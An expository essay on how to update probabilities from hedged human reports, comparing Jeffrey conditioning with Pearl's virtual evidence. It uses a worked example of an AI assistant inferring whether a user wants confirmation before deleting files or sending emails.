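# Updating on Uncertain Human Testimony: Jeffrey Conditioning, Virtual Evidence and Learning from Hedged Feedback

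## What a hedged report gives a learner to work with

People seldom know for certain what someone else wants, so when asked, they say "I think so", "probably", or "I'm about 80% sure she would want that". The hearer must then decide how far to change their mind. Probability theory has a well-established rule for learning a fact, but several conflicting rules for learning from a hedge. The dispute goes back at least to 1965, when the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a rule under which the hearer gives the claim a new probability and updates connected beliefs to match. In 1988 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed virtual evidence, which treats the hedge as a measure of how strongly some evidence supports the claim. A third option is to apply the ordinary rule to the fact that this person said these words.

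The learner is the person or machine whose beliefs change, and the reporter is the person whose uncertain statement the learner hears. The learner is now often software that has to work out what its user prefers. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sorts an assistant's evidence about a preference into three states: established, when the user has expressed the preference and nothing contradicts it; uncertain, when the evidence is thin or ambiguous; and revised, when newer evidence replaces older. The assistant then chooses a matching conversational move, such as asking or confirming. A hedge from a third party presumably belongs in the uncertain state. That gives the assistant good reason to be cautious, but it doesn't determine how confident the assistant should now be about the preference.

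### Degrees of belief and Bayes' rule

The usual starting point is that belief comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80% confident in a claim as having a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in it. Credences over a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must not be negative and must add up to 1. They belong to a particular learner, so two sensible people with different information can have different credences. A learner's prior is its credence before it receives a piece of news, and its posterior is its credence afterwards.

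Bayes' rule connects the two, and its simplest form uses odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.4 is odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) uses the example of a medical test for a disease that one person in a hundred has. The test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so after a positive test the odds are 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/117, or about 15%.

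The 90% in this example is a likelihood, the chance of the test result given that the patient has the disease. Anyone who reads it as the chance that the patient is ill overestimates that chance by a factor of six. The two likelihoods need not add up to 1 (here they add up to 0.95), because each is calculated under a different assumption. If both were half as large, their ratio would still be 18 and the patient's posterior would not change.

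Everyday English uses "likely" and "probable" interchangeably, which makes the statistical term "likelihood" confusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the term unfortunate but by now unavoidable. In its example, about 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of Americans that old died that year. Both percentages relate the same two facts, but using the first in place of the second would greatly overstate an older person's risk of dying.

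The difference matters for testimony because people can share a likelihood ratio more easily than a posterior. Two doctors who disagree about how common the disease is can still agree that a positive test multiplies the odds by 18. If one of them reports only "15%", the other cannot tell how much of that figure comes from the test and how much from the first doctor's prior. A reporter's "80%" has the same problem. It may be a probability of the claim, as it sounds, or a loose way of saying how strong her evidence is.

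### An assistant, two preferences and a colleague

Suppose an AI assistant looks after a woman's files and email, and is unsure of two things about her. One is whether she wants it to ask before it deletes files; call this E. The other is whether she wants it to ask before it sends emails; call this F. From experience with other users, the assistant starts with these priors:

| | F: ask before sending emails | not F | Total |
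|---|---|---|---|
| **E: ask before deleting files** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **not E** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

So P(E), the probability of E, is 0.4, and P(F) is 0.5. The two preferences tend to go together, as one might expect of cautious people. The probability of F is 3/4 if E is true and 1/3 if E is false. Evidence about deleting files is therefore also evidence about sending emails, even when nobody has mentioned emails.

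Now suppose the user opens the settings and switches on confirmation for deletions. E is now certain, so the assistant uses the ordinary rule, conditioning (philosophers also say conditionalization). It sets the probability of every possibility in which E is false to zero, then scales up the rest until they total 1, which here means dividing by 0.4. "Both" goes from 0.3 to 0.75 and "E only" from 0.1 to 0.25, so the probability of F rises from 0.5 to 0.75. "Both" is still three times as probable as "E only", as it should be, since the news gives no reason to favor one over the other.

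Now suppose that instead of the user's setting, the assistant gets only a message from a colleague of hers: "I'm about 80% sure she'd want you to ask before deleting files." The assistant should not set either row of the table to zero. Conditioning works only on a proposition that the learner has become certain of, and the colleague has not made E certain and doesn't claim to.

Jeffrey thought that a great deal of experience is like this. In one of his examples, a gambler sees a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident that the racecourse will be muddy, and therefore that Mudrunner, a horse that runs well in mud, will win. Nothing in the example becomes certain. Even if she were certain of something, such as exactly how the sky looked to her, she would struggle to put it into a sentence, let alone say how probable that sentence was on a muddy day.

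A spoken hedge is easier in one respect, because there is a definite sentence and the assistant can be almost certain that the colleague sent it. The assistant can condition on that, but the table above has no column for what colleagues say. It would first have to add one, with the probability that this colleague would write "about 80% sure" if E were true and the probability that they would write it if E were false. The message contains neither probability, only the figure 0.8, and the whole difficulty is working out what that figure measures.

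### What the 80% could be

Jacobs gives the example of an elderly neighbour, hard of hearing, who is only 60% certain that the alarm rang. He concludes that there is no widely accepted view of how to interpret such evidence or reason with it. The colleague's message could be interpreted in at least four ways.

The assistant could treat the 80% as a belief to adopt, replacing its own probability of 0.4 for E with 0.8. This is reasonable if the colleague knows everything the assistant knows and has also worked with the user for ten years, because the assistant's old figure then adds nothing to hers. Jacobs describes a design for systems of cooperating programs in which the designers explicitly require a program to replace its belief about a shared variable when another program communicates its own.

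The number could also express the strength of some evidence, which the assistant should combine with its prior. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation in a system that interviews patients. Patients say things like "I think I had a fever", and a language model turns each answer into a finding plus one of five confidence labels, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table converts the label into a weight. At full weight, the finding has its normal effect on the probabilities of the candidate diseases, and the effect shrinks to nothing as the weight approaches zero. The system never adopts the patient's confidence as its own probability of fever. *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) similarly treats an observation that comes with a probability of 0.8 as virtual evidence, so the model's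 prior still affects the result.

A third possibility is that the colleague is offering an opinion for the assistant to merge with its own. The assistant's estimate is 0.4 and hers is 0.8, and each may know something the other doesn't. The assistant might then settle somewhere in between, closer to the estimate it considers better informed. This differs from treating the 80% as evidence, because evidence can move the assistant past the colleague's own figure and a compromise can't. For example, two witnesses who have each seen a different clue can jointly justify more confidence than either has alone.

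Finally, the assistant could treat the message as an event to be explained, like a positive test result, and consider when this colleague would write "about 80% sure". If she writes it about everything, true or false, her message is no evidence at all. If she is cautious and writes it only when she has practically heard the claim from the user, it is much stronger evidence than "80%" suggests. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a similar approach to what people say. It assumes that people, being limited reasoners, will sometimes state the wrong preference by mistake, and it includes the chance of such mistakes in the likelihood. That model covers people's statements about their own preferences. To interpret a colleague's guess about someone else's preferences, the assistant would have to model both what she knows about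 the user and how she tends to express herself.

These readings give substantially different answers. An assistant that gave E a probability of 0.9 before the message moves down to 0.8 if it adopts the colleague's belief, but moves up if it counts the message as evidence for E. Jacobs finds a similarly wide gap in the medical example, where someone has read the test result in the dark and is 80% sure it was positive. Jeffrey's rule puts the chance of disease at 12%, and Pearl's puts it at 3%. Both are calculated correctly, so we can't choose between them by checking the arithmetic.

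The same ambiguity arises in measurements. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, give the example of a physics exercise in which someone times a falling ball and writes down 0.5 seconds, give or take 0.05. This could mean that the true time is around 0.5, or that the stopwatch showed exactly 0.5 and stopwatch readings scatter around the true time. The first interpretation calls for Jeffrey's rule and the second for virtual evidence, and in their experiments the wrong choice led to vastly different results. They also complain, with some justification, that most earlier comparisons of the methods avoid the question of when to use each. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, had at least separated the question of how to interpret an informal statement from the question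 of how to revise a probability distribution. Much of the disagreement about rules seems to be about interpretation.

Many writers call any evidence short of certainty "soft evidence." Kesmen and colleagues use the phrase for a Pearl-style update, whereas *Patient-level Information Extraction* avoids it for the same kind of update because the term also refers to a different type of uncertain evidence. Readers therefore have to check the formula to find out which type a writer means.

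### Three demands on a rule

The first requirement for an update rule is that the order of reports should make no difference when the order carries no information. Suppose one colleague is 80% sure of E, another is 60% sure of F, and the assistant reads their messages in the order the inbox shows them. The safety of the user's files shouldn't depend on how the inbox sorts messages. Ordinary conditioning meets this requirement, because ruling out two sets of possibilities leaves the same ones in either order. Updating on hedged reports may not. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) explains that soft evidence, in Jeffrey's sense, isn't objective data and has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs, which the first report has already changed when the second arrives.

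The proviso about information is essential because order often carries some. Jacobs asks what comes to mind on reading "Alice is pregnant; Bob visits Alice", and then the same two sentences in reverse. A colleague who writes "80%" at noon and "more like 50%" at two o'clock has changed her mind, and an assistant that treated the messages as interchangeable would miss that.

The learner should also count each piece of evidence only once. If the colleague sends her message again because she isn't sure it went through, the assistant learns almost nothing new. The same is true if two colleagues both base their 80% on one remark they overheard at lunch. This mistake is easy to build into a system. The method in *Patient-level Information Extraction* accepts several pieces of virtual evidence about one variable and treats each as a separate observation, so somebody has to check beforehand whether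 any of them restate the same source. The consultation system of Kesmen and colleagues asks about each symptom only once, which prevents the simplest repeats, but it also assumes that symptoms are independent of one another given the disease, and real symptoms may not be. A subtler kind of double counting occurs when the reporter's figure already includes what the learner knows. If the colleague had looked at the same data on other users that gave the assistant its 0.4, combining her 80% with that prior would use the data twice.

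The last demand is that trust should be revisable. Suppose the assistant learns a week later that the colleague had confused the user with someone else of the same name. This isn't evidence against E, but it removes the assistant's reason for raising the probability of E, which should return to roughly where it was. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg gives a similar example. Someone glances at a jelly bean, becomes more confident that it is red, and then hears that the lighting is tricky. Her confidence should fall, although the news about the lighting would not have been evidence about the bean's colour if she had heard it before she looked. A learner therefore has to record which reports or observations led to each change in its probabilities. An assistant that replaced its 0.4 with a new number without recording the source can't undo the change when it learns of the colleague's mistake.

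## Jeffrey conditioning: adopting a new probability

Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. In the version that Schwarz (2018) gives in *Imaginary Foundations*, someone glimpses a tablecloth in a poorly lit room and is then 60% confident that it is green and 40% confident that it is blue. Like the gambler looking at the cloudy sky, she has learned something without becoming certain of anything she could put into a sentence. Jeffrey wrote in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that the senses are not telegraph lines that deliver observation sentences.

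He supported this with a case from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener knows that the reader on a Shakespeare recording is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and thinks the two about equally likely. Then she hears the voice and is 90% sure it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound persuaded her, and with good reason, but she couldn't list them or even recognise the list if someone else wrote it out. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, call the demand for such a list "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

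Jeffrey generalized this into radical probabilism, the view that ordinary conditioning is only one of many legitimate ways to learn. On this view, knowledge doesn't need a foundation of certainties, and "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots" (Jeffrey, quoted in Huttegger 2017, *Radical Probabilism*).

### The rule and the example

Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Suppose the learner has somehow arrived at a new probability P′(Eᵢ) for each of them. Jeffrey's rule then gives the new probability of any other claim H:

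P′(H) = Σᵢ P(H | Eᵢ) P′(Eᵢ)

Here P(H | Eᵢ) is the probability the learner gave H before the news, assuming Eᵢ is true. The new probability of H is an average of these old conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of the Eᵢ. If one weight is 1, the others are 0 and the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

Take the colleague's message about deleting files. The partition is E and not E, and suppose the assistant adopts 0.8 as its own probability for E. The probability of F, that the user wants it to ask before sending emails, was 3/4 given E and 1/3 given not E. So the new probability of F is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/3, which is 0.67, up from 0.50. The full table changes like this:

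| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| E only | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2 |
| F only | 0.2 | 0.067 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.133 | 1/3 |

Jeffrey conditioning multiplies the probability of every outcome on the same side of the partition by the same factor. The Victorian mathematician William Whitworth was already solving puzzles this way. In one that Diaconis and Zabell reprint, news in favour of one runner reduces its chance of losing in the ratio 18 to 11, and Whitworth reduces each rival's chance of winning in the same ratio.

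The calculation of the new probability of F does not use the assistant's old probability for E, 0.4. Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* presents this as a convenience, because the rule works even for someone who had no prior opinion about E, as long as she has a new one and knows how the other claims depend on E. An assistant that had started at 0.1 or 0.9, with the same conditional probabilities, would therefore end with the same probabilities.

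Some conditional probabilities also change. The probability of F given E is still 3/4, but the probability of E given F has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. A second report that fixes a new probability for F will therefore usually move the probability of E away from 0.8, and the final beliefs can depend on which report came last.

### Rigidity

The rule has a short derivation. Any coherent set of new probabilities satisfies

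P′(H) = Σᵢ P′(H | Eᵢ) P′(Eᵢ)

because H must be true together with exactly one of the Eᵢ. Jeffrey's formula is the same except that it has the old conditional probability, P(H | Eᵢ), where this one has the new. The two agree for every H if, and only if, the update has left those conditional probabilities alone:

P′(H | Eᵢ) = P(H | Eᵢ) for every H and every i

This condition is called rigidity. Jeffrey took the word from mechanics, where an engineer first analyses a machine as if its rods could not bend. He added that the assumption holds only within rough limits, like the load limit of a bridge. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* points out that he never claimed it holds in general.

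He illustrates it with the claim that the reader on the recording, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The listener thinks this very probable if the reader is Olivier and improbable if he is Gielgud, and the voice gives her no reason to change either judgement. So when she becomes 90% sure that the reader is Gielgud, her confidence in the claim drops only because she has changed her mind about who is reading.

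Diaconis and Zabell apply the rule to a spoken report. A doctor is considering three upcoming operations of a new kind. Each may succeed or fail, so there are eight possible sequences of results. A colleague mentions that another hospital has done the operation 100 times with 80 successes. The doctor can't simply condition on this report, because the eight sequences don't include the other hospital's results. But the report contains no information about which of the three patients will do well. If she previously thought that two successes were equally likely to come in any order, she should still think so. She can therefore partition the sequences by number of successes, choose four new probabilities instead of eight, and use the rule to calculate the probability of each sequence. She must still choose those four herself, and her choice depends on how closely the other hospital's patients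 resemble her own.

### When the rule agrees with conditioning on the message

The assistant could condition on the colleague's exact words, so it needs a reason to use Jeffrey's rule instead. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) discuss this choice in *Jeffrey Pooling*, using the example of a reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win and then sees a columnist put the probability at 80%. (Their numerical example starts from the same four probabilities as the assistant's table.) They say the reader should condition on the columnist's having that opinion if she can. But she may never have considered how likely the columnist was to hold it, and even if she has, the calculation can be demanding. It is easier to settle the probability of a win first and then adjust her other probabilities by Jeffrey's rule.

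In many cases the shortcut costs nothing. Let M be the fact that the colleague sent this particular message. Conditioning on M gives

P(F | M) = P(F | E, M) P(E | M) + P(F | not E, M) P(not E | M)

Now suppose that the message bears on emails only through what it reveals about files. Someone who already knew whether E was true would then learn nothing about F from M, so P(F | E, M) = P(F | E) and P(F | not E, M) = P(F | not E). Statisticians say in this case that E and not E screen off F from M. Substituting gives

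P(F | M) = P(F | E) P(E | M) + P(F | not E) P(not E | M)

This is Jeffrey's rule with P(E | M) as the new probability of E. The agreement therefore also requires 0.8 to be the assistant's own probability for E given the message, not just the number the colleague wrote.

Screening off fails if the colleague also says something that is evidence about F even when E is known. Suppose she adds, "She's still upset about the draft that went to a client by accident," and that this remark is twice as probable if the user wants to be asked about emails as if she doesn't, whatever she wants for files. Suppose also that the assistant's probability for E after the whole message is still 0.8. The remark raises the probability of F given E from 3/4 to 6/7, and given not E from 1/3 to 1/2. Conditioning on the message therefore puts F at 0.79. Jeffrey's rule, applied to E and not E, still gives 0.67 because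 it keeps the old conditional probabilities of 3/4 and 1/3.

The usual repair is a finer partition. If the assistant uses all four rows of its table, rigidity can't fail within the table, but the assistant must find the four new probabilities (0.69, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10) by some other means, and the rule contributes nothing. The tablecloth example has the same problem. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* argues that green and blue were never a suitable partition, because what a glimpse shows about the colour depends on the lighting, the observer's eyesight and even whether she is dreaming, so the partition has to include all of these. That considerably weakens the original case for the rule, since a partition this elaborate is hardly easier to specify than the observation sentence that Jeffrey thought nobody could supply. Defenders can answer that a bad partition is the user's mistake,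 as Wagner (2011) does in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* when he replies to an objection about sources that later prove unreliable.

### The closest distribution to the old one

Another argument for the rule is that it changes the learner's beliefs as little as possible. The learner must give the members of the partition their new probabilities, and many distributions do that. Diaconis and Zabell prove that Jeffrey's rule picks one at the smallest distance from the old distribution, on each of three standard measures of distance. The most widely used of the three is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new distribution Q and an old one P it is

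D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log [Q(w)/P(w)]

where w runs over the individual possibilities, such as the four rows of the assistant's table. With natural logarithms, the table that Jeffrey's rule produces has a divergence of 0.33 from the old one. A rival table of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 also puts E at 0.8, but its divergence is 0.46. The difference comes from the conditional probabilities. Moving E from 0.4 to 0.8 costs 0.33 however the assistant does it, and the rival adds to this by also changing how probable F is given E and given not E.

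The result is weaker for another of the three measures, variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. Diaconis and Zabell note that Jeffrey's rule is not the only way to minimize it. Both tables are exactly 0.4 away from the old one, yet the rival leaves the probability of F at 0.50, as if news about files had no bearing on emails. Diaconis and Zabell also show that minimizing different measures can give different distributions when the learner changes two partitions at once, and they advise caution about any claim that one measure gives the only correct revision.

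Jeffrey didn't think that closeness justified his rule. Rigidity already justifies it where rigidity holds, and where rigidity fails, an answer's closeness to the old beliefs is no reason to accept it. For example, in the case of the remark about the draft, the closest distribution that gives E a probability of 0.8 still gives F a probability of 0.67, although the assistant has good reason to go higher. Jeffrey thought the distance results mainly showed that we have sensible measures of closeness, which might suggest what to do when no useful partition satisfies rigidity.

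*Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) gives a different divergence result. A learner uses its beliefs about some underlying state to predict observations, then receives a distribution of actual observations. Updating those beliefs by Jeffrey's rule reduces the divergence between the observed distribution and the one the learner predicts. This supports using the rule when the new probabilities are data, such as 80 successes in 100 operations. It gives less support when the 80% is a colleague's opinion about one user.

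### Where the 0.8 comes from

None of these arguments shows that the assistant should have moved to 0.8. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap raised this difficulty in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. Schwarz reports that Carnap had considered a similar relaxation of ordinary conditioning but gave it up because he couldn't say how an experience determines the new probabilities. Philosophers now call this the input problem. If someone looks at tea leaves, becomes 95% sure that the stock market will crash, and adjusts all her other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule, she has been unreasonable even though she followed the rule perfectly.

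The choice of partition is also open, and with a fine enough partition the rule permits any change except raising a probability from zero. Diaconis and Zabell show how to find a partition for any pair of old and new distributions that rule out the same possibilities. They group together the possibilities whose probabilities changed by the same factor, which leaves the proportions within each group unchanged. Suppose the assistant reads that the user probably wants to be asked about deletions, and concludes with 97% confidence that she doesn't want to be asked about anything. That is a valid Jeffrey update on the four rows of its table. Jeffrey wrote that using the finest partition is "simply to start over from scratch", so a useful partition has to be coarser. But this is advice about convenience, and the rule still permits the absurd update.

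Jeffrey's own answer was that we shouldn't look to a formula for the inputs. *Decision* describes Bayesian theory as a kind of logic, a framework for keeping judgements consistent as they change. Whether a particular probability suits a particular situation is a separate question, just as a logic textbook can explain which arguments are valid without listing which premises are true. Jeffrey agreed that some ways of responding to experience are better than others, but he thought people could respond well, as the listener did with Gielgud's voice, without being able to write down how.

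Schwarz objects that this leaves too little constraint on how beliefs may change. Once rigidity is granted, Jeffrey's rule follows from the probability calculus, so it adds nothing to the requirement that beliefs be coherent at each moment. Ordinary conditioning was supposed to add a standard for changing beliefs, and Jeffrey removed that standard without replacing it. Yet a chemist who dips a litmus strip into a solution isn't free to draw any conclusion she likes from the colour. The objection seems right as a criticism of the rule as a full theory of learning, but it doesn't count against using the rule once someone has settled the inputs.

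It is also hard to fill the gap with a simple rule. If each kind of experience had a fixed new probability attached to it, the learner's earlier information would make no difference. Schwarz gives the further example of a second look. If one glimpse of the cloth raises the probability of green from 0.3 to 0.6, an identical glimpse a moment later should have almost no effect, while a view from another angle might have a large one. The probability 0.6 alone doesn't show which views the observer has already had.

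Schwarz imagines designing a robot that searches for mushrooms. Its designers could program in how probable each sensor signal is in each kind of surroundings, and let the robot combine this with its current beliefs by Bayes' rule. This works better than programming it to adopt fixed probabilities about its surroundings after each signal, because each new signal would then wipe out what it had learned before. But if the probabilities of the signals are part of the robot's own beliefs, it is simply conditioning on the signal, and Jeffrey's rule is an unnecessary intermediate step. The robot doesn't need a description of the signal, only a tag such as "A" or "B" that is different for each signal.

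For an assistant that reads messages, the text of the message is already such a tag. Jeffrey's main reason for giving up ordinary conditioning, that nobody can put the evidence into words, is therefore much weaker for testimony than for candlelight. The practical reasons that Pettigrew and Weisberg give still apply, and they may well be enough to justify using Jeffrey's rule to carry a change in the probability of E over to F. But the designer must also write the step that sets the new probability of E. Copying 0.8 from the message is one answer to this input problem, but it makes a strong assumption, because the colleague's opinion then replaces everything the assistant previously knew about whether E is true.

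## Virtual evidence: treating the report as a likelihood ratio

Judea Pearl's method keeps the assistant's own 0.4 as the prior and treats the colleague's message like a test result, as a likelihood ratio that multiplies the prior odds. The philosopher Hartry Field had already suggested an equivalent parameter for sensory evidence. Pearl designed the method for Bayesian networks, diagrams that let a computer handle many connected probabilities. In *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, he explains that nodes represent propositions or variables, arrows represent direct dependencies between them, and conditional probabilities give the strength of those dependencies.

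### An imaginary observation

*The Certainty Factor Model* (2016) gives a version of Pearl's example about Mr. Holmes and his neighbours. Dr. Watson telephones Holmes to say that he can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Holmes is getting ready to rush home when he remembers that Watson is a tasteless practical joker. Holmes is certain that Watson called, but he can't condition on the alarm having sounded, because the call may be a joke.

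*Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) describes how to put such a claim into a network. Holmes adds a node for Watson's claim, with a single arrow running to it from the alarm node. He specifies how many times more probable the claim is if the alarm is ringing than if it isn't. He then marks the new node as observed and runs the ordinary algorithms for certain evidence. Suppose he had put the odds that the alarm is ringing at 1 to 20, and he chooses a ratio of 4, which is low because of the jokes. The odds become 4 to 20, so the probability that it is ringing rises from about 5% to 17%. His probability of a burglary also rises, but only because the alarm is more likely to be ringing, since Watson's call has no other connection with burglars.

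The new node can represent evidence that Holmes couldn't describe. The listener who hears John Gielgud's voice on the recording can say that whatever she heard was nine times as probable if the speaker was Gielgud as if he was Olivier. If she began with even odds, she ends up 90% sure it was Gielgud, without having to list the features of the sound.

The assistant can treat its message in the same way. Suppose it reads "about 80% sure" as 0.8 to 0.2, a ratio of 4:1, which is only one of the ratios those words might deserve. The odds on E, that the user wants it to ask before deleting files, were 2 to 3. They become 8 to 3, a probability of 8/11 or 0.73. For the rest of its beliefs, the assistant multiplies each row in which E is true by 4, leaves the other rows alone, and divides everything by the new total:

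| | Before | Weighted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| E only | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| F only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.00 |

The probability of F, that she wants it to ask before sending emails, is now 7/11, or about 0.64. The probability of F is still 3/4 given E and 1/3 given not E. Rigidity holds because the imaginary observation has an arrow from E and none from F.

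If a message also contains direct evidence about emails, the assistant can apply that evidence to all four rows. For example, the colleague's remark about the draft sent by accident is twice as probable if F is true as if F is false. If the remark and the 80% are separate pieces of evidence, the assistant multiplies their ratios, which gives the rows weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. E and F both come out at 0.78. This method has an advantage over Jeffrey's rule, which needs the four new probabilities as inputs, because the assistant only has to judge how well each row would explain what the colleague wrote.

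### Why only the ratio matters

Suppose the colleague would send this message with probability 0.4 if E were true and 0.1 if it were false. The weighted rows are then 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, and the total is 0.22. Every figure is a tenth of the one in the table, so dividing each row by the total gives the same answers. A factor common to both likelihoods always cancels.

This means the assistant doesn't have to estimate the absolute probability of the message, which would be almost impossible. Colleagues rarely write to it about deletion preferences, and the probability that one of them would do so today, in these words, is tiny whether or not E is true. The assistant only has to judge how many times more probable the message is if E is true than if E is false.

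A message that is equally probable whether E is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1:1 and changes nothing. If the colleague says "50%", and the assistant reads this as 0.5 to 0.5, E stays at 0.40 and F at 0.50. Under Jeffrey's rule, an assistant that adopts her 50% raises E to 0.50 and F to 0.54. If she says "40%", Jeffrey's rule changes nothing, because 0.40 was already the assistant's probability for E, but a ratio of 2:3 lowers E to 0.31. More generally, according to Jacobs, you learn nothing from an uninformative report under Pearl's rule, or from a report of what you already believe under Jeffrey's.

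Either treatment of "50%" can be right. If the colleague means "I really couldn't tell you", the assistant has no reason to change its probability. If she knows everything the assistant knows and more, and has concluded that the chances are even, the assistant should probably change its probability to 0.5.

### Converting one rule into the other

Chan and Darwiche showed that each rule can reproduce the other's result. To get the effect of Jeffrey's rule from Pearl's method, the learner divides the new probability of each member of the partition by its old probability and uses the results as the likelihoods:

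λ₁ : λ₂ : … : λₙ = P′(E₁)/P(E₁) : P′(E₂)/P(E₂) : … : P′(Eₙ)/P(Eₙ)

To move the probability of E from 0.4 to 0.8, the assistant needs a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 to 0.2/0.6, which is 2 to 1/3, or 6:1. Multiplying the prior odds of 2:3 by 6 gives 12:3, a probability of 0.8. The probability of F is then 0.67, as it was under Jeffrey's rule. Conversely, an assistant that applies Pearl's method with a ratio of 4:1 makes exactly the same change as one that applies Jeffrey's rule with a new probability of 8/11 for E.

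The conversion is useful for Bayesian networks, which store many small tables of conditional probabilities instead of one large table of every combination. Peng and colleagues explain that Jeffrey's rule can't work directly on a model in that form. Many network programs do accept likelihood ratios, however. In Peng and colleagues' example, a variable B has a probability of 0.44 in the network and the new information raises it to 0.70, so the user enters 0.70/0.44 to 0.30/0.56, or roughly 3:1.

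It also explains the gap between 12% and 3% in Jacobs's example of the medical test read in the dark. Before anyone looked, a positive result had a probability of only about 6%, because the disease is rare and false positives are uncommon. With Pearl's method, a 4:1 report raises that to about 20%, while Jeffrey's rule sets it to 80%. To match Jeffrey's rule, Pearl's method would need a ratio of about 64:1, which is high for a result read in the dark.

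### Why the conversion doesn't settle the choice

The ratio that reproduces Jeffrey's rule depends on where the learner started. The following table applies both rules to "80%" for assistants with different priors for E:

| Prior for E | Pearl's method with 4:1 | Jeffrey's rule with 0.8 | Ratio that Jeffrey's rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 36:1 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 6:1 |
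| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4:1 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 4:9 |

The two rules agree when the prior is 0.5. Adopting the colleague's figure amounts to treating her message as very strong evidence for E if the assistant's prior was 0.1, but as evidence against E if its prior was 0.9. The implied ratio for the same message therefore depends on the assistant's prior.

According to Chan and Darwiche, in a passage that Jacobs quotes, the two methods differ in what the learner has to specify. Jeffrey's rule requires the effect of the evidence on the learner's beliefs, which reflects both the strength of the evidence and what the learner believed before, while Pearl's method requires only the strength. Jacobs also mentions a pair of labels from Goldszmidt and Pearl, "all things considered" and "nothing else considered". These labels also apply to the colleague's 80%. The figure is a candidate for the assistant's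 new probability if she reached it after weighing everything, including whatever the assistant knows, and a candidate for a likelihood ratio if it describes only the force of something she noticed. A learner that knows the conversion formula still has to find out which she meant, and Munk and colleagues accordingly say that the conversion is of "purely algorithmic significance".

Some inputs fit one description much better than the other. Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015), in *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks*, recommend likelihoods for an imperfect sensor or an unreliable source, where the learner doubts the observation but not its original model. They recommend a new probability distribution when someone applies a model to a subgroup of the population it was built for. For example, if the assistant's 0.4 comes from users in general, and a survey finds that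 80% of the people in this user's department want confirmation before deletions, then 0.8 is a sensible new starting point for E. It would be odd to multiply the old odds by 4, since the 80% describes a more relevant group and isn't an adjustment to the old figure.

Software makes it easy to enter the wrong kind of input. In April 2014, Ben Mrad and colleagues checked nine network programs and found that four used the ambiguous term "soft evidence" for likelihoods. A user who typed 0.8 and 0.2 into one of these four, expecting to set the probability of E to 0.8, would get 0.73 and might not notice.

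### How far one report can move a belief

A learner may want to know the most that one report could do to any of its beliefs, including ones it hasn't thought to check. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use a measure of distance that answers this. It compares the possibility whose probability grew by the largest factor with the one whose probability grew by the smallest:

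D = ln max [P′(w)/P(w)] − ln min [P′(w)/P(w)]

Here w runs over the individual possibilities, such as the four rows of the assistant's table. For any claim, including claims about what is true if something else is, the measure then guarantees that

old odds × e⁻ᴰ ≤ new odds ≤ old odds × eᴰ

With a single report about E, eᴰ is the likelihood ratio, or its inverse if the report counts against E. A 4:1 report therefore can't multiply or divide the odds on anything by more than 4. It changes the odds on E by the full factor of 4 and moves the odds on F from 1:1 to 7:4, a factor of 1.75. No claim that started at 1% probability can rise above 3.9%.

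A small Kullback–Leibler divergence does not guarantee a small change in odds. Raising a claim's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 multiplies its odds by 101, but the divergence is only 0.04. By comparison, the divergence was 0.33 when the assistant used Jeffrey's rule to move the probability of E from 0.4 to 0.8.

Chan and Darwiche also calculate how strong evidence must be to produce a desired probability. In their example, a fire alarm is ringing, the probability of a fire is 36.67%, and someone wants to install a smoke detector that would raise it to 80% when it goes off. The odds on fire have to increase by a factor of about 6.9, so by the guarantee above, no detector with a smaller likelihood ratio could be enough. Their solution is a detector with a ratio of 8.1, with false-positive and false-negative rates of about 11%. Its ratio has to be higher than 6.9 because it responds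 to smoke, which is imperfect evidence of fire.

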